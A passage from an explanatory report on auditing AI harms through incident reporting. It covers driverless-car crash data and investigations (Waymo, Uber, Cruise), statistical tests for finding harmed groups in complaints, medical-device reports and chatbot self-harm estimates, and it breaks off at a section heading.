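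A standard reporting form would not ensure that coders agree. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) repeatedly refined the definitions and examples for their classification of AI harms, and Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the differences between coders without eliminating them. Intangible harms such as discrimination remained especially hard to classify. A form also would not show how many times a system was used. It only helps once somebody has noticed a failure and decided to report it, so it would miss victims who never learned that an algorithm had rejected them. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* therefore proposes combining a standard classification with mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and adding an agency to investigate incidents and recommend safety measures.

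Companies are best placed to fill in such a form because they have the logs and the engineers, but after eight years McGregor has concluded that they mostly will not. He attributes this to legal risk. An incident is by definition a harm, and under American tort law a plaintiff needs a harm to claim damages. A company that writes a frank internal account of what went wrong may have to hand it over in a lawsuit, where the other side's lawyers will quote it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting on the outcome. Governments could collect the data instead, but McGregor expects powerful companies to resist any collection that increases their liability. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because sharing vulnerabilities already has wide support.

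McGregor bases this on conversations with companies and governments, and he has not measured how many incidents go unshared for legal reasons. The incentive he describes is real, though. Lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing incidents, but they also produce court filings and news coverage, which contributors then submit to the database. More litigation could therefore raise the number of public records even as companies disclose less. McGregor adds that many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models without calling them incidents. An auditor with the right to inspect a company's files would do well to ask for those records by name.

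## Crash statistics and crash investigations for driverless cars

Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States have less choice about disclosing their failures. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required manufacturers and operators named in its Standing General Order to report crashes. In a 2026 comment to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. Some operators also publish how far their cars drive, so an auditor can have data on both failures and exposure, which is rare for AI systems.

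### What companies must report

The Order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must always watch the road. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a guide to the data, companies must report a crash if one of these systems was on within 30 seconds of it and either someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes that led to a tow or at least a set amount of property damage.

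A driverless taxi typically belongs to the company that runs it and carries many sensors, so the company usually knows about a crash almost at once. Private owners drive most Level 2 cars, and a manufacturer without a good data link may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. When NHTSA first released the data, consumer complaints were the second-largest source of Level 2 reports. A carmaker with good data links will therefore report more crashes than a rival without them, even if their cars crash equally often.

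An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 added a property-damage threshold for reporting less severe crashes of automated driving systems. It also ended most cases of several companies reporting the same crash. Both changes would reduce the number of reports even if the cars drove as before.

The Order doesn't require companies to say how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA therefore warns that one firm may report more crashes than another simply because it runs more cars over many more miles. A firm with 60 crashes in 30 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 10 crashes in 2 million, but it would look six times worse by raw count.

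### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with those of human drivers. Waymo now applies the same method on a regularly updated web page. By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

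Waymo's crash counts come from its reports under the General Order. Crash counts for human drivers come from police records, and their mileage comes from state traffic estimates. Both human figures cover only passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways.

The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Rates also differ within a city, so the analysts weight the human rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and they do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their citywide rate is three. If Waymo's cars do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is five.

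NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the police-reported rate for human drivers to allow for them. This estimate supplies the reporting probability in the reporting identity, and it comes from outside evidence (insurance data and a national telephone survey). The true figure may differ between cities, but even without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbag crashes and serious injuries have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

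The choice of unit can also distort the comparison. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human rate must also count crashed vehicles. An analyst who compared Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet as safe as human drivers look about 70% more dangerous.

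The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts that treats the human rate as known.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
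| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals account for chance but not for error in the human benchmark. Such error could eliminate Waymo's advantage in injury crashes only if the true human rate were less than a fifth of the estimate.

The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. Front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below the benchmark, at 88 compared with 169. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault, and even a car that drives very carefully can't do much to avoid being hit from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the mix of crash types across every company that files reports. It didn't use mileage, so it doesn't measure rates, but its results are consistent with Waymo's, because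 a type of crash that falls faster than the total also shrinks as a share of the total.

### Is the average driver the right rival?

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or driving cars without modern safety features. Critics can fairly ask why a new technology should get credit for beating them. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

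The part of the objection about old cars has a better answer. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven cars. Modern safety features therefore explain very little of the gap. Claims are also a useful check on Waymo's own reports because someone other than Waymo makes them.

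Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for driverless taxis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared automated cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Automated cars with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as the human drivers. Among the driverless fleets, Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, had a higher crash rate than Waymo. But the study had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise. Waymo says public data on taxi and ride-hail drivers still don't cover enough outcomes for a full comparison.

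Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the hour because the traffic estimates are annual averages. Its cities also have little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to its reliance on pre-mapped urban roads. These limitations make it unclear how Waymo would compare with a sober taxi driver or how it would perform in a Minnesota winter, but they don't come close to explaining a fivefold difference from average drivers on the same streets.

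When Waymo studies how well its cars avoid collisions, it compares them with a model of a sober, attentive driver, although it lacks the mileage data to turn that comparison into a crash rate. It made such a comparison after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That estimate comes from Waymo's own model and covers only braking after the child appeared. A careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have been going slower than 17 mph. NHTSA is also investigating how the cars should behave near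 schools at drop-off time.

### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In a table of crash rates, her death would appear only as one fatality over the total miles driven by Uber's test cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, obtained the car's logs and video from Uber. Federal law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which removes some of the legal risk that McGregor thinks keeps AI companies quiet.

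NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified the woman and predicted her movement.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
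| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 140 feet to stop within the system's own braking limits, and it was still 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact.

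Once the software had recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber's engineers had programmed this delay because they worried about violent braking for hazards that didn't exist. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the system to respond to that situation with a warning sound and a gradual slowdown instead of full braking. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

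The operator was supposed to be the safeguard, but video from inside the car shows her looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It ruled out fatigue, intoxication and mechanical faults, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

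People could reasonably rank these causes differently, but each suggests its own remedy. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as the system allowed even when braking could only soften the impact. A rate of deaths per mile could have given Uber a reason to stop testing, but it couldn't have revealed that the software was discarding people's earlier positions. The investigation can't show how often that flaw would have caused deaths.

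### What the first accounts of the Cruise crash left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first public account described the human driver's collision and the taxi's braking but not the dragging, and journalists saw a video that ended before it. Cruise's first report to NHTSA under the General Order also omitted the dragging.

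Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and its rules for that case called for pulling out of traffic. The lawyers found that Cruise staff had played the full video in meetings with officials, sometimes over a faltering internet connection, without mentioning the dragging. They attributed this to poor leadership and bad judgement, and found no proof of intent to deceive. Because Cruise paid for the inquiry, an auditor should treat its conclusion about motive more cautiously than its engineering findings. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

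Crash statistics correctly count this as one injury crash. The taxi's worst decision was to move again after it had stopped, because staying where it was would have spared the woman further injury. An analyst who read only the first report might reasonably conclude that the taxi had been unlucky. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes promptly, before they have verified every detail, so early reports will often be incomplete. Investigators need the recordings to tell an incomplete report from a misleading one.

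### The buses that Waymo passed

Evidence that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses came from outside the crash data. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop while a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm loads or unloads children. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded 19 illegal passes. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the school district said that one car had passed just after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. By late January 2026, Blad reports, Austin had documented 23 violations and Atlanta nine.

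According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, after which a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

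The violations continued, and at least one looked like the failure described in the recall but had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a question to an assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

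The illegal passes could not have shown up in Waymo's crash rates, because no car hit anyone. Even a few injuries would have been hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that one illegal pass in a hundred injured a child. The 32 passes recorded in Austin and Atlanta would then have caused about a third of an injury on average, in a dataset with 183 injury crashes. The overall rates also combine miles from many software releases, most of which didn't have this defect.

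Statistics other than crash counts did help. According to the recall report, Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October 2025 while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed buses with their stop arms out. Waymo had those figures because it monitors its own fleet. An outside auditor with only the General Order data would have seen nothing unusual, and would have needed footage from the school districts' cameras to find the problem.

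The defect doesn't refute the crash rates either. Those rates measure injuries and airbag deployments across all driving, and a fleet can have far fewer of both while handling one dangerous situation badly. If a Waymo car had hit a child getting off a bus, the rates would have included that crash. But a favourable average doesn't excuse the defect, because Waymo could fix it without losing its safety gains elsewhere.

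It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that they are better, citing the more than 10,000 violations a year that human drivers had been committing around Austin's buses. But human drivers also encounter far more school buses than Waymo's cars do. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter for both groups, and Waymo has said only that its cars have thousands of encounters a week nationwide.

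On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the violations it knew of had occurred after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, according to the Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA still has to sort the later violations by cause to determine whether the fix was ineffective, as the timing suggests. If most resemble the one on 12 January, the software update may have worked as intended, and Waymo will need to change how its remote assistants handle school buses.

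## Finding harmed groups from complaints about a single system

Pooling is easier to justify when every report concerns the same system. Suppose an online bank uses an AI system to detect fraud, and customers complain that it froze their accounts for no good reason. An auditor may not be able to tell from the complaints how often this happens, but she may see whether it happens more to some customers than to others. A single customer can't know whether she was unlucky or belongs to a group that the system treats worse. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), many organisations that collect such reports never set out to analyse them together, and their reporting systems seem to have had little effect beyond the individual reports.

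### A ratio from drug safety

Drug-safety researchers use disproportionality analysis to check whether a suspected side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. *Metabolic Disturbances Associated with Beta-Blocker Therapy* uses it to compare heart drugs and notes that the European Medicines Agency recommends it for the agency's own database. Researchers usually compare one drug with others, but an auditor can compare groups of users in the same way. In this invented example, the bank has received 300 complaints.

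| | Frozen account | Any other complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 70 |
| Group B | 20 | 180 |

The odds that a complaint from group A concerns a frozen account are 30 to 70. For group B they are 20 to 180. The reporting odds ratio divides one by the other:

**(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 180) = 3.86**

The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 7.2. *Sex- and age-specific musculoskeletal adverse events of isotretinoin*, a study of an acne drug, counts a result as a signal if there are at least five reports of the harm and the lower end of the interval is above 1. Group A easily meets both conditions.

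The table includes neither exposure nor unreported cases, so a ratio of 3.86 doesn't mean that the bank freezes group A's accounts 3.86 times as often. The ratio also depends on unrelated complaints. If another 230 customers in group A complained about a confusing new app, the ratio would fall to 0.9 and the signal would disappear, even though the bank had frozen the same number of accounts.

The ratio stays the same if a group complains more readily about everything. If group A filed twice as many complaints of both kinds, its odds would be 60 to 140, the same as 30 to 70. But the ratio is misleading when group A is more inclined to report frozen accounts in particular, perhaps because a lawyer is collecting such cases. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists legal cases and media coverage among the influences on drug reports, and adds that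 several people may report the same event.

A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that researchers had never verified the vast majority of signals from such analyses. At the bank, the auditor should read the 30 complaints and ask for the records of frozen accounts.

### Testing after every complaint

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. All the reports concern one kind of harm, so unrelated complaints can't distort the result, but the auditor has to know what share of the users belong to the group.

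She first chooses the groups, which may overlap (women, people over 65, women over 65), and finds out what share of users belongs to each. Then she picks a factor, β, to set how much over-representation she will tolerate. The null hypothesis for each group is:

**group's share of reports < β × group's share of users**

If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the auditor looks for evidence that the group files more than 20% of the reports. She updates the evidence for every group each time a report arrives and raises an alarm when the evidence for any group passes a threshold.

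Checking this often would produce too many false alarms with an ordinary statistical test. If the auditor runs a test once, it may have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If she runs it on all the reports so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it grows with further checks. She could instead wait for a fixed number of reports and test once, but the system might go on harming people in the meantime.

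Dai and colleagues' preferred solution works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, the auditor starts with one dollar and, before each report, bets a tenth of her money that it will come from the group. The odds are four to one, which is fair if the group files exactly 20% of reports. A win multiplies her money by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. If the null hypothesis is true, she can't expect to make a profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of her dollar ever growing to ten dollars is at most one in ten. That limit covers the whole sequence of bets, so she can check after every report and stop whenever she likes. If the group files 40% of reports, her money grows by about 7% per report and reaches ten dollars after roughly 32 reports. In the actual method, the stake changes after each report, depending on how the earlier bets turned out.

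An auditor who tests 29 groups this way has 29 chances of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. The auditor then needs 290 dollars before she can accuse the system of harming any one group, which takes roughly 80 reports in this example. With 115 groups she would need 1,150 dollars, which takes about 100 reports, so testing about four times as many groups requires only about 20 more reports.

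A group's size matters much more, because equally severe harm can take far longer to detect in a small group. Suppose one group makes up 10% of users and another makes up 1%, each files twice its share of reports, and the auditor tests 29 groups with β set at 1.5. Even with the best possible stakes, she would need about 630 reports to flag the larger group and about 7,400 to flag the smaller one.

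Dai and colleagues also tried a simpler test, which counts a group's reports and compares the total with a rising threshold. A strict version limits false alarms however few reports there are. An approximate version limits them only once there are many reports, so the auditor has to set a minimum number of reports before the test can raise an alarm.

### When over-representation means more harm

The guarantee against false alarms concerns shares of reports. To draw a conclusion about harm, the auditor also needs to know how reporting differs between groups. Dai and colleagues use the number of reports per harmful event, counting mistaken reports as well. Over-representation is then the product of two things:

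**share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)**

The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the fraction in brackets is at most *b*, a group that is over-represented by a factor of β has a relative risk of at least β ÷ *b*. For example, if no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, a group that is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 has a relative risk of at least 1.4.

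When that condition fails, a group can set off an alarm just by complaining more. Suppose the bank has 10,000 customers and wrongly freezes 5% of accounts in every group, but customers in group A are twice as likely to complain about a wrongful freeze.

| | Group A | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrongly frozen accounts | 100 | 400 |
| Share who complain | 40% | 20% |
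| Complaints | 40 | 80 |

Group A has 20% of the customers and a third of the complaints, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.67. With β set to 1.5, the test will eventually flag group A, and more complaints will only strengthen the false signal. An auditor who knew that group A might file 1.67 times the average number of complaints per frozen account would calculate a minimum relative risk of 1.5 ÷ 1.67, or 0.9, which is too low to support an accusation.

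She can't learn *b* from the complaints themselves. If she also has complaints about other problems, the reporting odds ratio is a partial check. If those problems were equally common in both groups, and group A were twice as likely to complain about them too, the ratio would be 1.

### Heart inflammation after vaccination

Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that COVID-19 vaccines can cause, mostly in young men. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two American agencies run together, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patients can report to it voluntarily, while manufacturers and health professionals have legal duties to report. Dai and colleagues divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex and ran the tests on the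 reports in the order in which they had arrived in 2021. With β at 2 and a permitted 10% chance of any false alarm, the tests flagged two groups of young males at these points:

| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate count | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Strict count | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |

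The boys came later partly because regulators did not authorise vaccination for ages 12 to 15 until May. Raising β to 3 delayed the betting test's first alarm by just 19 reports, to 5 April. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the betting test raised an alarm within the first 100 reports in about 80 of them.

That is fast, but Dai and colleagues knew what they were looking for. They suggest that a database administrator in 2021 could have learned to watch for myocarditis from the case studies doctors were publishing at the time. The administrator would thus have identified the harm from a handful of patients, then counted reports of it to find who suffered it most.

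Dai and colleagues chose a β of 2 by assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. On that assumption, an alarm shows that some members of the group really had myocarditis after vaccination, but it doesn't show how many, or that the vaccine caused it. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so they would probably be over-represented even if the vaccine were harmless. Vaccine monitors usually deal with this by comparing reports with the historical rate of the condition, sometimes for each subgroup. The bank's auditor has the same difficulty if group A sends more money abroad, because any fraud detector might then freeze more of that group's accounts.

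### Mortgages with simulated complaints

The second trial used American mortgage applications from 2019. Journalists at *The Markup*, a news site that investigates technology, had found racial disparities in approvals even after controlling for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues divided about 183,000 applicants at three of the largest lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted applicants as harmed if the lender refused them a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

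No complaints existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated them in three ways. In the first, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In the second, every refused applicant complained. The third reversed the first, so most complaints came from people whom the lenders had some reason to refuse. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orders of the complaints.

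| Who complains most | Complaints before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Complaints before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants in the worst position | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Dai and colleagues don't name the flagged groups, but on average those groups did suffer the harm more often than other applicants. Alarms came sooner when the complaints were less accurate, so a fast alarm is not a sign of good evidence. The approximate count test was faster still, but sometimes much worse at finding harmed groups. With β at 1.6 and most complaints coming from applicants in the worst position, it raised its first alarm after an average of 271 complaints, and the flagged groups had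 an average relative risk of only 1.05. The strict count test never raised an alarm within 40,000 complaints when β was 1.8 and the complaints were the most accurate.

Dai and colleagues could check the flagged groups only because they had everyone's applications. When all refused applicants complained, one group filed 2.3 times the average number of complaints per harm. With β at 1.8, the guaranteed relative risk would have been 1.8 ÷ 2.3, or 0.78, so an auditor with only the complaints could not have ruled out that a flagged group was better off than average.

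The measure of harm divides refusals of financially healthy applicants by all of a group's applicants, so it can differ between groups that lenders treat alike. Suppose lenders refuse 10% of financially healthy applicants of every race. A group with 800 healthy applicants out of 1,000 will have 80 such refusals, and a group with 400 out of 1,000 will have 40, so the first group's risk will look twice as high. A fairer test for discrimination would compare only financially healthy applicants, and the auditor would then need to know each group's share of those applicants.

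### Reports on AI medical devices

The United States already has a public database of reports that covers AI medical devices, the FDA's MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

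A bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes and Dario's blood-glucose monitor together account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but in their table the top four product codes account for 82%. Either way, an analyst who pooled all the reports to learn about "medical AI" would mostly be studying microbe identification and glucose readings. The two products may not be unusually faulty. Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers might be more diligent about reporting, and some of the glucose complaints involved user mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

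Most AI devices don't appear in the MAUDE database. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found MAUDE reports for only 52 of 903 devices. They also searched manufacturers' safety notices in 18 European countries, and 826 devices appeared in neither source. Yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of all the recalls in the study.

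All 943 reports lack the location of the event, 32% lack its date and 30% lack the reporter's occupation. Dates and occupations are missing more often than in reports on other medical devices. The categories can also mislead. Both reported deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report indicated that the device was responsible. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged that AI might have contributed to the event in 108 of them. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

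A search for harmed groups would be especially hard because, as Babic and colleagues point out, MAUDE reports can't show whether a device's error rate differs by age, sex or race. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and he turns out to be healthy, it may still have been right about the odds, so even a careful doctor may have nothing to report. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is overstating the risk, and only someone with all 100 results can see that. Manufacturers rarely publish such a comparison before a device goes on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no reported assessment of bias for 91% of the devices it examined.

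In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system to replace its separate adverse event databases, and planned to add MAUDE in May. This should make the reports easier to search, but the launch doesn't change what companies have to submit, as Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains.

### Who knows the users?

Before running Dai and colleagues' test, an auditor needs to know what share of the system's users belongs to each group, and an error in these shares can produce a false signal. If she believes that group A makes up 10% of the bank's customers when it really makes up 20%, a proportionate 20% share of the complaints will look twice as high as expected. The shares may also change while the complaints are coming in. During a vaccination campaign, for example, different age groups become eligible at different times.

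Dai and colleagues could get user shares from the government in both trials. The CDC published vaccination coverage separately by age and by sex, so they estimated the share of young men by multiplying the two. A federal law makes lenders disclose their mortgage applications, but the data come out with a two-year lag, so an auditor testing complaints as they arrived would have to ask the lenders directly.

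For most AI products, as for many medical devices that don't use AI, only the company has figures on how widely the product is used. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel that protects patients during radiotherapy, relied on yearly sales data from the manufacturer. Sales data alone wouldn't be enough to find a harmed group, because they don't show who the patients were. A bank knows its customers' ages but may never have asked about race, and a chatbot company may know neither.

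The complaints have to record the same characteristics. VAERS doesn't record race or ethnicity, so Dai and colleagues couldn't look for racial differences in myocarditis. The bank could add a question about race to its complaint form, but that would help only if someone also surveyed its customers about race. The survey could also ask people whose accounts the bank had frozen whether they complained, which would give the auditor an estimate of *b*.

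She should also look for signs that people organised their complaints. The basic version of the test assumes that reports arrive independently, so if 60 reports are enough to raise an alarm, 60 people who agree in a group chat to complain can also raise one.

The groups can also be defined by which batch or version of a product people used, rather than by demographics. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine to find a badly made one, and an auditor could compare versions of an AI system in the same way. The company's logs should show exactly how many people used each version. If the company assigned versions at random, people using the new version should be about as ready to complain as people using the old one, so a clear excess of complaints would be good evidence that the new version does more harm.

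## Chatbots and self-harm: estimated rates and individual deaths

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Auditors usually don't have usage figures of this kind. Researchers have since used OpenAI's figures to estimate whether chatbots are getting better at handling such conversations. Also in 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued the company. A San Francisco court has to decide whether OpenAI is liable for his death.

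### A question with four parts

Mengesha and colleagues begin with their target quantity, which they state in four parts:

- **Subject:** conversations between American users and chatbots.
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it.
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, here 2024 compared with 2025.

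The risk event is something the chatbot writes, so a conversation counts whether or not the user was harmed, and the estimate will not include a number of deaths.

The analyst then estimates harm (the number of risk events) and exposure (the number of opportunities) separately, using the best evidence she can find. At Tier 1 she takes a figure directly from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. At Tier 2 she combines partial sources. At Tier 3 she asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range is too wide (for example, 1,000 to more than 100,000), she abstains (Tier 4). Her confidence in the result can be no higher than her confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

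The two trends together place the problem in one of four classes.

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep watching |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: continue as before |

If the direction of either trend is too uncertain, the problem is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues put AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms in this category. A yearly survey by the telecoms company Verizon recorded 117 data breaches at such firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large firms probably reflected changes in who had supplied Verizon with data. There was no usable figure for exposure either, because nobody counts all the attacks that fail.

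### From two suicides to ten thousand harms

Mengesha and colleagues set a minimum for the number of harmful chatbot responses by having a language model search the AI Incident Database and estimate how many harmful events each matching record described. The model found two matches for 2024, both individual suicides, for a harm count of two. For 2025 it found the twelve matches described earlier, with a harm count between 10,014 and 110,025.

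Two of the three composite stories account for almost all of the jump. One reported OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other described chatbot characters, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. Without these two stories, 2025 would have only ten matches.

OpenAI's statement shouldn't have added anything to the harm count. The number of people who raise suicide with ChatGPT measures exposure, not how many of them got a bad answer. The software should also have abstained under its own rules, which require at least three full matches in each year, because 2024 had only two. So the database can't support a trend here, although Mengesha and colleagues describe its counts as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate.

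The OECD monitor had the same problem. It returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories.

### Four million and twelve million conversations

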